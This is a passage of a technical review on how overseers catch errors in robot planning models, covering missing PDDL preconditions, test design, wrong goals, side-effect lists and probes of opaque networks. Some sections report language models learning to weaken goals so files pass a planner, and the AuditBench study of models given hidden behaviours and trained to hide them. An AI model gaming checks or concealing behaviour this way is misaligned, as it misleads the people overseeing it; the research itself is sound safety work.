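### Why more examples did not restore the rule

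Aguilar Martín tested in several ways whether two sizes of GPT-5.4 could infer the tiebreak from examples when the written rules omitted it. Given 54 real transitions that demonstrated the tiebreak, both models wrote programs that were 95.9% accurate but still lacked it. With 120 examples built from artificial positions, the larger model's program fell to 0.4% accuracy because the model broke rules it had previously got right while trying to fit positions that cannot arise in a real game. When the written rules included the tiebreak, the smaller model encoded it correctly on the first attempt.

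Each of these attempts was a single run, but a larger experiment had the same outcome. In 120 runs with 40 to 200 games each, and new games for every round of corrections, no program contained the tiebreak. Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error messages had been cut off before they showed the expected result, so the language models had hardly seen the evidence. With complete messages, 12 more runs still failed to produce the rule. In nine of them, the program was about 99.9% accurate and got only the tiebreak wrong. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet examined the mismatched positions but trusted the incomplete rules over the games, concluding that calling the positions draws "already matched the specification".

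Language models can recover some missing rules. In the later study, they wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when it was a simple threshold, such as the position of the wall, and the sample included contact with it. When the rule applied within a two-dimensional region, such as a disc that stops anything entering it, they recovered it in none of 156 attempts and most often wrote a threshold instead. They could calculate a missing constant if they knew the region's shape and location, so the difficulty was finding the right kind of rule. Stronger language models may well overcome this.

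Even a better language model can't infer a rule from a sample that doesn't involve it. Programs with and without the rule predict every recorded transition identically, so any reason to prefer one must come from elsewhere, such as the written rules or general knowledge. A language model might use general knowledge of how glasses behave to add `(clear ?x)` without seeing an accident, but it might also add something false. In the later study, four of GPT's programs contained a stop that did not exist, and nothing in their samples contradicted it.

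An overseer who sees 99.9% accuracy but the same few cases failing after every correction should suspect that a rule is missing. It is better to examine those cases and write the rule down than to collect more data.

### Testing where the agent will go

Aguilar Martín also used a separate game, Beacon, to show how a better choice of test games can expose an error. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and must make eight correct moves to survive. The correct moves depend on the type, so an attentive opponent can infer the type from them. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type. Two random players reach the guessing stage about once in 65,000 games, while competent players always do.

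A program for such a game also needs a function that works out what a player can infer from the opponent's moves. Aguilar Martín deliberately made this function wrong in the final round only. A test on 2,000 random games made 8,156 checks and found no errors. The agent that used the function then lost every game, whereas two agents with the correct function always draw. When a competent planner with the correct rules played one of the 2,000 test games, the test found four errors and rejected the function.

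Beacon is an artificial game designed to make random testing fail, but the remedy should work more widely. If a finished program passes a test on 8,000 new games, half of them played by a competent planner, one can be 95% confident that errors of the kind the test detects occur in at most 0.075% of that planner's games. This bound doesn't apply to a planner that plays differently, and the test requires a trusted source of correct answers.

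The test also has to cover the case that the model gets wrong. Someone who moves the plate competently will unstack the glass first, so a recording of this never shows what happens if the robot lifts both. The test reveals the missing `(clear ?x)` only if it checks whether `pick-up` is possible for the plate at the start, while the glass is still on it, and uses a reliable source to establish that it isn't. Running the robot's own plans in a good simulator could help, because those plans exploit the missing precondition.

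Success at a task is weaker evidence than passing such a test. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes PDDLego+, a system in which a language model writes PDDL while exploring a text game and corrects it when planning or an action fails. Wrong operators persisted in successful runs that never exposed them. Of ten action models from successful searches for a coin in a set of rooms, only three were complete. Five omitted a parameter for the agent's current room from `open-door`, and two lacked a condition about closed doors in `move`. Reused unchanged in new games, the complete models led to success in 67% of trials and the incomplete ones in 40%. With only ten models, the size of the difference is uncertain.

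Scripted tests can also cover situations that seldom arise by chance. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 30 scenarios for a survival game, from collecting wood to making an iron sword. They also generated illegal outcomes, such as a stone pickaxe made without the materials, and checked whether a learned model assigned the true outcome a higher probability. By ordinary accuracy, one method did far better than a random model, since its predictions needed about 11 edits to match the true next state, compared with 122. But it ranked the true outcome first only 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the random model. Khan and colleagues' own method did so 18.7% of the time.

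*Mind-Studio* (2026) searches video game recordings for unusual transitions before a language model writes the code, and for one game it ensures that the selected transitions include ropes and conveyor belts. Both approaches are much more efficient than random testing if somebody can list the mechanics that matter, or if the recordings contain them. Such a list can be written for a game with known source code, but a list for a kitchen would have the same kind of gaps as the action model.

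### What the vocabulary cannot express

All of these tests compare predictions with outcomes using only the model's own predicates, so a model with no `broken` predicate can pass them even if the robot breaks glasses.

People's behavior can still reveal that something is missing. In one example from *Domain Concretization from Examples*, a robot whose model has no predicate for `hot` has to bring a worker an object from a 3D printer. It watches a person apply coolant to the object before delivering it. In the robot's model, coolant only makes the object wet, which delivery doesn't require, so the robot's shortest plan is to deliver the object immediately. If the person always takes the shortest plan that works, the extra step must have a purpose that the model leaves out.

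The paper's program invents an unnamed predicate, such as `pred_1`, and inserts it where it would make the person's plan the shortest one. It looks for the fewest changes that explain all the demonstrations. Several versions of the model usually fit, so it then searches for a plan that is likely to work across them. The program cannot discover that `pred_1` stands for heat, but an overseer could quickly find out by asking why the person applied the coolant.

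In the kitchen example, the robot's model yields a four-step plan for moving the plate, but that plan tips the glass off, so a person would take five steps. The comparison would flag this difference, but the program might explain it wrongly. It is built on the assumption that missing predicates never appear in the goal, so it would search for a hidden condition that prevents tipping, when the person just wants the glass intact. People also take unnecessary steps out of habit, which would cause false alarms. The method detects nothing if the person's plan is valid in the robot's model and as short as the robot's own.

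### Noise as a warning sign

Another approach is to let the model admit that its rules don't explain everything. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, did this for a simulated robot that stacks blocks. When a tall stack topples, the blocks can land in countless ways, and writing a separate effect for each would be hopeless. Their rules therefore list a few likely outcomes and put the rest into an extra outcome called noise. One example, for picking up a block from a table, is equivalent to this:

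```
pick up X from table Y, if the hand is empty:
    0.8   the hand holds X, and X is no longer on Y
    0.1   nothing changes
    0.1   noise
```

Noise is an outcome with a probability but no list of the facts that change. It relaxes the usual convention that anything an operator doesn't mention stays the same. A default rule applies when no other rule does, and predicts either no change or noise.

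To keep the learner from calling everything noise, Pasula and colleagues score a set of rules by

*S* = Σ log *P*(observed outcome) − 0.5 × (number of conditions and effects in the rules)

They give any particular outcome under noise a very low probability, so the learner prefers a specific explanation if it can find a short one. Suppose it has seen 100 lifts, of which 95 went as expected and five sent a glass flying. Without `clear`, the best it can do is to assign noise a probability of 5%. Adding `(clear ?x)` as a condition moves the five accidents to the default rule and makes the other 95 lifts certain. If nothing else falls under the default rule, this improves the first term by

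−95 ln 0.95 − 5 ln 0.05 ≈ 19.9

and costs only 0.5 for the extra condition. The learner will add `clear` if it has the predicate. It may even be able to construct it, since Pasula and colleagues let their learner define new predicates from old ones, for example `clear` as "nothing is on it".

If the learner finds no such condition, the 5% noise remains in the rule, where an overseer can question it and look up the five recordings behind it. This is an advantage over an ordinary PDDL operator, which would predict an intact stack every time with no indication of uncertainty.

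However, a noise probability measures how often something unexplained happened, but not how serious it was. A gripper that slips harmlessly in 5% of lifts gets the same noise probability as one that smashes a glass in 5%. Pasula and colleagues reasonably leave out events that are too unlikely to plan for, but an unlikely accident can still be serious. The noise probability also covers only changes that the learner has observed and can describe. An accident that is absent from the recordings doesn't count towards it. If the model lacks `broken`, a broken glass doesn't count either, because every fact that the model predicted still came true.

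### Marking doubtful lines

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* lets a model's author record doubts before any accident happens, by listing preconditions and effects that may or may not be real. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the candidate models in which it reaches the goal. If the author gives `(clear ?x)` a 50% chance of being a real precondition of `pick-up`, the three-step plan that breaks the glass has a robustness of 0.5, while the careful five-step plan has a robustness of 1. A planner that must reach a robustness of 0.9 will unstack the glass, even though nobody has established whether it needs to.

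A plan's robustness depends on what the model assumes about failed actions. In the paper's example, a plan has two actions, either of which might achieve the goal. The first fails if it requires a certain fact that doesn't hold, and the second has a 50% chance of having the needed effect. If the model's author thinks the first action requires the fact with probability 0.9, the plan fails with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its robustness is 0.55. This calculation assumes that an action whose preconditions don't hold does nothing and the robot carries on. If a failed action instead ruins the plan, robustness falls to 0.1. The stricter assumption is clearly the right one for lifting a plate with a glass on it.

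These marks give an overseer a short list of questions, many of which an experiment can settle. To test the doubt about `clear`, someone could put a plastic cup on a plate and have the robot lift the plate. Repeating the attempt doesn't make a bad plan safer, because the uncertainty is about a fixed fact rather than chance. If `pick-up` requires a clear plate, every attempt to lift a plate with something on it will fail.

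The method assumes that the true model is among the candidates, so a robustness of 1 means only that the plan works whichever of the marked omissions turn out to be real. Marking every possible omission would leave an overseer hardly better off than marking none. A household model with 22 operators and eight relevant predicates for each has 176 places where a precondition could be missing.

The marks are likely to be more useful if they don't depend only on what the author thinks of. A learner can mark the conditions that its traces neither confirm nor rule out, and a language model can suggest others. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* proposes a protocol in which a language model flags possible omissions in a world model, with evidence for each, and human annotations show how many of the flags are correct. The language model could also flag that tipping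 a glass might break it, which would require a new predicate, not just a mark on an existing one.

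## Wrong goals and side effects the goal does not forbid

Even with a complete and correct action model, the kitchen robot can break the glass if its goal is wrong. The resident may have asked for the right thing, but a language model turned the request into a PDDL goal that means something else. An overseer can catch this error by comparing the goal with the request. Or the goal may match the request, but the resident left out something they care about. Comparing the two won't reveal this error because the missing preference isn't written down in either.

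### Goals that mean something else

A resident asks for the plate and the glass to be put on the side table, and the language model writes only `(on plate side-table)` as the goal. The file parses, the planner finds a plan, and a plan validator confirms that the plan reaches the goal. None of these checks uses the resident's request. Dropping a fact from a goal never makes the problem harder, because every plan that meets the full goal also meets the shorter one. If the language model writes `(on plate kitchen-table)`, which is already true, the planner succeeds with an empty plan.

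*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) measures how often such files are wrong. It pairs about 146,000 descriptions of planning problems with correct PDDL, in three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The language model gets the operators and has to write the objects, the initial state and the goal. Comparing the text would reject some correct files, because different files can describe the same problem. With three blocks, for instance, "a is on b and b is on c" implies that c is on the table, so adding that fact to the goal doesn't change its meaning. The benchmark's program adds to each goal every fact that must hold in all reachable goal states, turns both problems into graphs, and looks for a one-to-one match between their objects.

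Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed, 94.4% had a solution, and 24.8% were correct. The goal was wrong less often than the last figure suggests. Files also counted as incorrect if they had errors in the initial state, and many failed because GPT-4o declared types for the objects in domains that don't use types.

Newer language models have nearly closed this gap. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on about 60 of the benchmark's problems, with and without a worked example in the prompt. Each model had up to three attempts, with feedback from a parser, a planner and a second language model as critic. The researchers also tried problems with durations, quantities such as fuel, and an objective to minimize or maximize. The ranges below cover both kinds of prompt.

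| Language model | Benchmark problems: correct | Timed and numeric problems: passed every check | Timed and numeric problems: matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27–42% | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The last column is hard to interpret. For these problems, the researchers could only compare the files' structure, without filling in implied facts, so a file that doesn't match may still be correct. But some files were definitely wrong. In one description, a planetary rover had to deliver a soil sample with as few recharges as possible. GPT-4.1-mini's file had the right goal but no objective to minimize recharges, and it passed every check, including the critic's.

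Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic, also GPT-4.1-mini, had approved three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the seventeen faithful ones. In one case it reported a contradiction because a crate was both `clear` and on another crate, although a crate can be both. A stronger critic would probably do better, but the researchers didn't audit one by hand.

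Planner success is also risky as a training signal. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, point out that a language model rewarded for solvable files can learn to weaken goals or remove constraints. They designed their training to limit this. Their seven-billion-parameter model solved 70.8% of the problems but only 66.3% faithfully, so about one in sixteen of its successes solved a different problem from the one given. Automatic repair can also miss wrong goals. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the planner's error messages to correct a file until it can be solved. A wrong goal that is solvable from the start therefore never triggers a repair.

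A better test is to run the plan and check the result against the original goal. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) runs each plan in a simulator that the language model never had access to, and counts it as a success only if every action works and the final state meets the real goal. The system succeeded on 89.6% of 106 problems. But someone had to encode those goals correctly beforehand. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem circular, because checking a formal specification's meaning requires a correct formal specification.

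A household request has no such reference, but the resident knows what they asked for. Goals are also short. They averaged between about two and five facts in the problems Rosa and colleagues used. Noticing that a one-line goal omits the glass is much easier than judging everything a set of formal constraints permits, which people do poorly.

### Listing what the goal did not ask for

If the resident never mentioned the glass, reading the goal back won't help much. But with an explicit model, software can predict everything a plan will change and pick out the changes that nobody requested. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define these changes for PDDL-style problems. Writing *start* and *end* for the sets of facts that are true before and after the plan, the side effects are

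facts in *end* that are in neither *start* nor the goal, plus facts in *start* that are not in *end*

Take the kitchen model that includes `tip` with its effect `(broken ?x)`, and the goal `(on plate side-table)`. Running the four-step plan, which tips the glass off the plate, gives seven side effects:

| Newly true | No longer true |
|---|---|
| `robot-at side-table` | `robot-at kitchen-table` |
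| `clear plate` | `on plate kitchen-table` |
| `on-floor glass` | `stacked glass plate` |
| `broken glass` | |

A resident who reads this list before the robot moves has a good chance of objecting to `broken glass`. They don't have to think of the danger themselves or work out which operator causes it, because the comparison lists the effect even though the goal doesn't mention it. They can then add `(not (broken glass))` to the goal and ask for a new plan.

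The other six entries are less useful. The plate can't reach the side table without leaving the kitchen table, and few people mind where the robot ends up. To shorten the list, software could show only how two plans differ. The careful five-step plan, which unstacks the glass first, shares five of its six side effects with the four-step plan, so the resident would only have to choose between a glass on the kitchen table and a broken glass on the floor.

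In a companion paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise discuss earlier systems that consult people. One asks users which features of the state are safe to change. Another generates a varied set of plans and lets the user choose. A user who knows something the model lacks can then avoid harm that the model doesn't predict, but people may not want to read several plans for every task.

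### Where the comparison fails

The list of side effects grows with the plan. Klassen and colleagues computed it for twelve small test problems, and an ordinary planner's plans had between 5 and 17 side effects each. A plan to tidy a whole kitchen could have hundreds, and a resident who gets such a list every evening will probably stop reading it.

Harm that the robot later undoes doesn't appear on the list. Suppose the robot unplugs the smoke alarm to use its socket and plugs it back in before finishing. The fact `alarm-on` is true at the start and at the end, so it isn't listed, although the household had no alarm in between. Listing every fact that changes at any point would fix this but make the list longer. Even the four-step plan would gain two entries, because the gripper is temporarily holding the plate and not empty.

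If somebody knows which conditions to rule out, the planner can avoid them throughout the plan. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planning with a formula that must stay false at every step. Its planner learns during the search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon them early. For the smoke alarm, the formula would be `(not (alarm-on))`, but somebody has to think of the alarm in advance for this to protect the household.

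The comparison also covers only effects that the model represents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) treats some incompleteness as inevitable in any model. How much the list helps an overseer depends on what the model omits. If the model has no `broken` predicate, the list still contains `on-floor glass`, and most people would guess that the glass broke. If `pick-up` lacks the precondition `(clear ?x)`, the model predicts that the glass travels safely on the plate, so the list for the three-step plan has only three entries: the robot's new position, its old position and the plate's old position. This list is shorter and more reassuring than the correct model's, even though the plan also breaks the glass.

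### Changing as little as possible

Software can also use the comparison to find the plan with the fewest side effects, without asking anyone. Klassen and colleagues turn this search into an ordinary planning problem with penalties. After the plan reaches the goal, the planner has to check off every fact outside the goal, with a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed and none for the rest. The plan with the lowest total penalty is therefore the one that changes the fewest of these facts.

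This would save the glass, but only narrowly and in an odd way. If the robot also has an operator for stacking things, it has these options in the kitchen:

| Plan | Steps | Side effects in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tip the glass off, then move the plate | 4 | 7 |
| Unstack the glass, then move the plate | 5 | 6 |
| Move both, restack the glass on the plate, drive back | 10 | 1 |

The method chooses the ten-step plan, in which the robot makes a second trip for the glass and then returns to where it started, though no resident asked for either. The number of side effects also depends on which predicates are in the vocabulary. Without `broken`, tipping and unstacking each have six side effects, so counting them gives no reason to prefer the plan that keeps the glass intact. An author could give `broken` a larger weight, but would then have to decide in advance which facts matter.

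Klassen and colleagues' results show that the number of side effects is a poor measure of harm. In one of their problems, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't enter oily squares, and there are three places in total that they might want to reach. Minimizing changes reduced the number of side effects from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In a floor-painting problem, minimizing changes reduced the number of side effects from six to two but made another agent's goal unreachable, which the ordinary plan had not done.

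### Harm as what others can no longer do

Klassen and colleagues therefore also define harm through its consequences for others. They imagine that one agent acts first, and afterwards some agent, possibly a different one, gets a chance to pursue a goal of its own. The first agent's plan has a harmful side effect if the other agent could have reached its goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards. Given a list of possible goals, each with an agent and a weight *w*, a plan's score is

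score = Σ *w*(goal, agent) × [the agent can no longer reach the goal]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest score. If the weights are the probabilities that each agent and goal comes next, this plan is the least likely to get in the next agent's way.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had an earlier, related idea in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They reward a reinforcement-learning agent for preserving its own ability to do other tasks later. Klassen and colleagues object that this can miss harm to others. For example, a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter people may not be able to.

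In the kitchen, suppose the resident may later want to drink from the glass, and in the model drinking requires an unbroken glass. Tipping then scores 1 and unstacking scores 0. The robot's position and the bare plate don't count because they don't stop anyone from doing anything, so the robot has no reason to make the second trip. In the oil example, the truck can clean up to three squares. A plan that takes account of the animals' goals has the truck do this, and blocks one goal instead of three. This was the only goal such plans blocked across all twelve problems.

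A stricter definition of harm covers other agents' plans as well as their goals. After the cleaning, the raccoon can still reach the fountain where it washes its hands, but not by its intended route. This counts as harm under the stricter definition because the raccoon has to find a new plan.

The computation is slow because the planner must check whether each of the other goals is still reachable. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while planning that protected other agents' goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, plus up to 50 seconds of preparation. Faster planners may reduce these times.

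Supplying the right goals is harder. Klassen and colleagues wrote their goals by hand, and warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could disrupt unlisted ones. If the resident's listed goal is to have a drink and the cupboard contains five more glasses, breaking one doesn't change the robot's score. The robot could break five glasses over five evenings, still without changing it, because the method considers only one goal after each plan. The definition also covers little of the harm that doesn't prevent anything, such as a scratch on a table that is still usable.

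### When the person expected a different plan

People rarely specify that a glass should stay intact, probably because they don't imagine that anyone would knock it over. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) use this observation to explain wrong goals. A person writes a goal with some idea of what the robot can do and how it will do the task. The goal is adequate for the behavior the person expects, but the robot may have other ways to satisfy it. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a goal misaligned if the robot's model allows a plan that achieves the stated goal but not the true one.

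In their example, a user asks for tea, expecting good leaves. The robot would take the closest ones, which are poor leaves at the bottom of a cupboard. The user also suggests a plan, which is to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't follow this plan because it can't climb ladders. But the plan still contains information about what the user wants.

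To use this information, the robot needs a second action model that describes what the user believes about the robot. It runs the suggested plan in this model to find the final state the user has in mind. The method assumes that this state would satisfy the user, which bounds the true goal from both sides:

stated goal ⊆ true goal ⊆ expected final state

The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. If it can achieve the entire expected final state, in its own way, it does so and asks nothing.
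2. Otherwise, it asks about one fact at a time, such as whether the user minds if the robot doesn't use a ladder.
3. It stops asking when it has a plan that achieves everything the user confirmed and everything it has not yet asked about, or when it finds that the user wants something impossible.

It asks first about the facts whose answers are likely to settle whether the goal is achievable. For this it estimates how likely each fact *f* is to belong to the true goal:

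*P*(*f*) ∝ exp(−β × |length of the user's plan − length of the shortest plan for the stated goal plus *f*|)

Both lengths refer to the user's model, and β controls how closely the method expects people to stick to the shortest plan. Fetching a ladder is pointless if any tea will do, but makes sense if the user wants the good leaves. Adding the leaves to the goal brings the two lengths closer, so the robot infers that the leaves probably matter. By the same reasoning, it infers that the ladder may matter too, so it has to ask. In this example, the method needed 4.2 questions on average.

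Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking "are you sure that's all?" would fail because people can't list requirements they have never imagined anyone violating. Nobody specifies that tea should contain water, but anyone can answer "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" Similarly, the list of side effects works because it includes the broken glass, so the resident doesn't have to think of it.

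In the kitchen example, the method could save the glass without asking the resident any questions. Suppose the resident doesn't know that the robot can tip things over and suggests the careful five-step plan. They expect the plan to end with the glass intact on the kitchen table, which the model can express with an extra fact such as `intact`. The robot can achieve this whole final state, so it does.

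The experiments used 25 problems from five competition domains. The researchers removed one fact from each goal to create the stated goal, and removed random preconditions and delete effects from the true model to create the user's beliefs. The robot didn't need to ask anything in 13 problems. In the others, the share of candidate facts it asked about varied widely. On average, it asked about 29 of 55 in one planetary-rover problem and about ten of twelve in three of the five logistics problems. A program answered every question correctly, so the results don't show how well people would handle that many questions.

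The method also needs a lot of information. Somebody has to supply the model of the user's beliefs, and the user has to suggest a plan. If a resident has to spell out five steps for every errand, such as putting away a plate, doing the errand themselves may take no more effort.

### Does an accurate model reveal a wrong goal?

Engineers who write an action model by hand for one task usually write the goal too, so the two tend to fit. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that learned models break this connection. The person who states the goal may not know the model's vocabulary and may never have thought carefully about the situation it describes. But a learned model can have a rich vocabulary that includes facts its users would not have thought of. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise list six reasons why a goal may be incomplete. The second column below is an inference from how the comparison of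 start and end works, since nobody has tested it on people.

| Why the goal is incomplete | Does listing the side effects help? |
|---|---|
| The person doesn't realize that the robot could cause the change | Yes |
| The person misunderstands a predicate, such as how small an object must be to count as `small` | Hardly, because the list uses the same predicate |
| The person doesn't know which predicates exist | Yes |
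| The model has no predicate for the harm | Only if a related fact gives it away |
| The model wrongly implies that the harm can't happen | No |
| The person expects the robot to use common sense | Yes |

An accurate model with a rich vocabulary therefore helps if somebody looks at its predictions before the robot acts. It helps less when the robot fails to do something it should. If the glass starts beside the plate and the translation omits the glass from the goal, the glass never moves, so it doesn't appear in the list of side effects. The overseer has to read the goal as well as the list to catch the error.

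A more accurate model can also make an incomplete goal more harmful. Before the robot learns `tip`, the planner returns the careful plan, so it doesn't matter that the goal omits the glass. Suppose the robot then learns `tip` with all the right effects, including `broken`. The model is now more accurate, but for the same goal the planner returns the plan that breaks the glass. Adding an operator or removing an unnecessary precondition gives the planner more plans to choose from, while restoring a missing precondition such as `(clear ?x)` gives it fewer.

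The risk is therefore greatest when a correction makes shorter plans possible and nobody reviews what those plans change. An engineer who adds `tip` to the model could rerun the household's usual goals and compare the side effects with the earlier ones. The new side effects would include `broken glass`.

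## How explicit models compare with opaque ones

An explicit model predicts a list of facts, so an engineer can rerun a household's usual goals and compare the side effects. If the robot instead used a neural network that predicts camera images, the engineer would have to look for the broken glass in those images. That is harder, but the engineer could also compare the network's predictions with what happens, test how the agent behaves, or look for facts about the state in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Explicit models make errors easier to catch only if inspecting them works better than these methods.

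### Checking the predictions

The simplest check is to have the network predict the result of an action, carry out the action and compare the two results. This turns up many discrepancies, most of which may not matter. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026), agents practised in a learned simulation of their environment, and the researchers replayed 512 of the recorded attempts in the real one. In 456 of them, the options the agent could click differed from the simulated ones, but only 11 attempts got a different verdict on whether the agent had succeeded.

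Other methods flag doubtful predictions before the agent acts on them. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a network with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks, including walking, gripping objects and arcade games. Some of its predictions look plausible but depart from what really happens. Given an unfamiliar maze, for instance, such a network might put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Hansen and Wang use three warning signals, none of which requires knowing the right answer:

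- They turn the predicted state into an image, encode the image again, and measure how far the result is from the original prediction.
- They measure how much the prediction keeps moving while the network refines it.
- They generate the prediction several times from different random noise and measure the disagreement.

On 9,000 new video sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the prediction error. Errors were concentrated in situations that the training data rarely covered. If the robot's training footage seldom shows anyone lifting stacked dishes, the signals should be high for the glass on the plate. An ordinary PDDL operator gives no such warning. But Hansen and Wang tested only simulated tasks and don't know whether their results carry over to real robots.

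Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, had less success with two simulated navigation tasks. They trained a separate network as a detector, using real transitions, to assess whether a predicted state could follow from the current one. They counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong. Given one wrong and one right prediction, the detector rated the wrong one as more suspicious 80% of the time in one task and 69% in the other, against 50% for guessing. It could also locate the wrong part of the image. A second detector, which checked whether the action taken could explain the predicted change, scored 49%, although this check is closer to what an operator describes. They explain that the predictor receives the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions tend to fit the action.

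These tests used recorded behavior. The detector may perform worse on actions chosen by a planner, because optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026).

An overseer can also search for mistakes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks to continue records of chess games. The training data did not include the rules, but the researchers knew them, so any illegal move was a definite error. Each network played black against a program that made only legal moves. In the strongest attack, the program chose the move after which the network assigned the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows the results for one network, trained in the usual way on ten million random games.

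| How white chose its moves | Games in which the network made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The legal move the network thought most likely | 17% |
| At random | 67% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97% |

The deliberate attack succeeded in at least 97% of games against each of the twelve networks trained on random games. This supports the testing view and shows that a model can be tested without being readable. But Balogh and Jelasity needed the rules of chess to recognize an illegal move. They were checking an opaque model against an explicit one they knew was correct, and nobody has an explicit model like that for a kitchen.

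Finding an error in a network also doesn't give an overseer a line of code to edit. Alrasheed and colleagues adjusted the suspicious parts of each prediction, which reduced the error by 6% in one task and 3% in the other. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that a signal in language models' activations revealed false output, but steering the models with that signal did not fix it. Retraining works better. Hansen and Wang used one of their warning signals to decide what to record, collected 50 recordings for each of ten unfamiliar tasks, and retrained the network on them, which raised its average control score from 0.28 to 0.33. But retraining can change predictions anywhere, so an overseer would have to repeat the earlier tests.

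### Looking for facts in the activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and is trained to predict a fact that people understand. An early example used Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of moves. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

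An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output was a board with one square altered. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is evidence that it was using that information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls this kind of intervention an important check on any probe.

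The chess networks mostly failed a similar check. In one of Balogh and Jelasity's attacks, white chose the moves that most disrupted a probe that reads the position of the pieces from the network. If the networks relied on the information that the probe reads, this attack should have caused many illegal moves. Against all twelve networks trained on random games, it caused fewer illegal moves than when white played at random. An overseer could read the correct position from such a network just before it makes an illegal move.

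A probe's accuracy also depends on which features it is trained to predict. In the Othello network, linear probes, which only weigh and add up activations, got at least a fifth of the squares wrong when distinguishing black discs from white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that they are about 99% accurate when they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that, in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, linear probes for the content of each cell reached only 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit was already in a given row, column or box were right every time.

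Opaque models therefore have a vocabulary problem too. Someone has to think of the concept `broken` and label examples of it before training a probe. But if the network already represents breakage, the overseer can add the probe at any time without changing the robot.

Even a good probe finds only facts about the state, not rules like those in an operator. A probe might show that the robot's network represents the glass as being on the plate. To learn whether the network treats the glass as an obstacle to lifting the plate, the overseer would have to edit the activations to remove the glass and see whether the predicted outcome changes. This test could reveal something like a precondition, but only for the situations the overseer tries.

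### Looking for planted flaws

In language models, researchers have measured how often flaws in a whole network are detected. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 copies of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They then trained the copies not to admit to the behavior. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each copy and made ten guesses about its behavior. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

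It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool had a helper model write many varied texts for the target to continue, which raised the rate to 58%. Tools that examine the activations did less well. They raised the average from 40% to 47% on the copies that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four points on the copies with the most effective training against confession.

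Evidence from inside a network can also be hard to interpret. One tool breaks activations into features with readable labels. On a copy biased against AI regulation, it helped the investigator succeed in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1. On the copy that faked solutions, it showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator usually failed to guess what was wrong.

A stronger investigator would probably do better, but allowing ten guesses makes success easier, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not count false alarms. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results for planted behaviors may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. A newer method retrains a small part of the network on a fixed set of examples. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), this can expose a hidden behavior without anyone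 knowing what triggers it, but the researchers have not compared it with other methods yet.

The 58% cannot be fairly compared with the 83% of planted errors that GLM 5.2 found in PDDL files, because the investigators and the flaws were different. The PDDL errors were random edits that nobody had tried to hide, while the language models had been trained to conceal their flaws. The hidden behaviors also resemble wrong goals more than wrong preconditions. An explicit specification has an advantage with wrong goals, because a planner pursues only the goal in its file.

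### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have asked overseers to find the same error in both an explicit model and an opaque one. The experiment on apartment prices came close, because people saw the same flawed model with or without its formula, but they were using the model rather than auditing it.

A better experiment could work as follows:

1. Start with a simulated kitchen and a correct action model, and delete `(clear ?x)` from `pick-up`.
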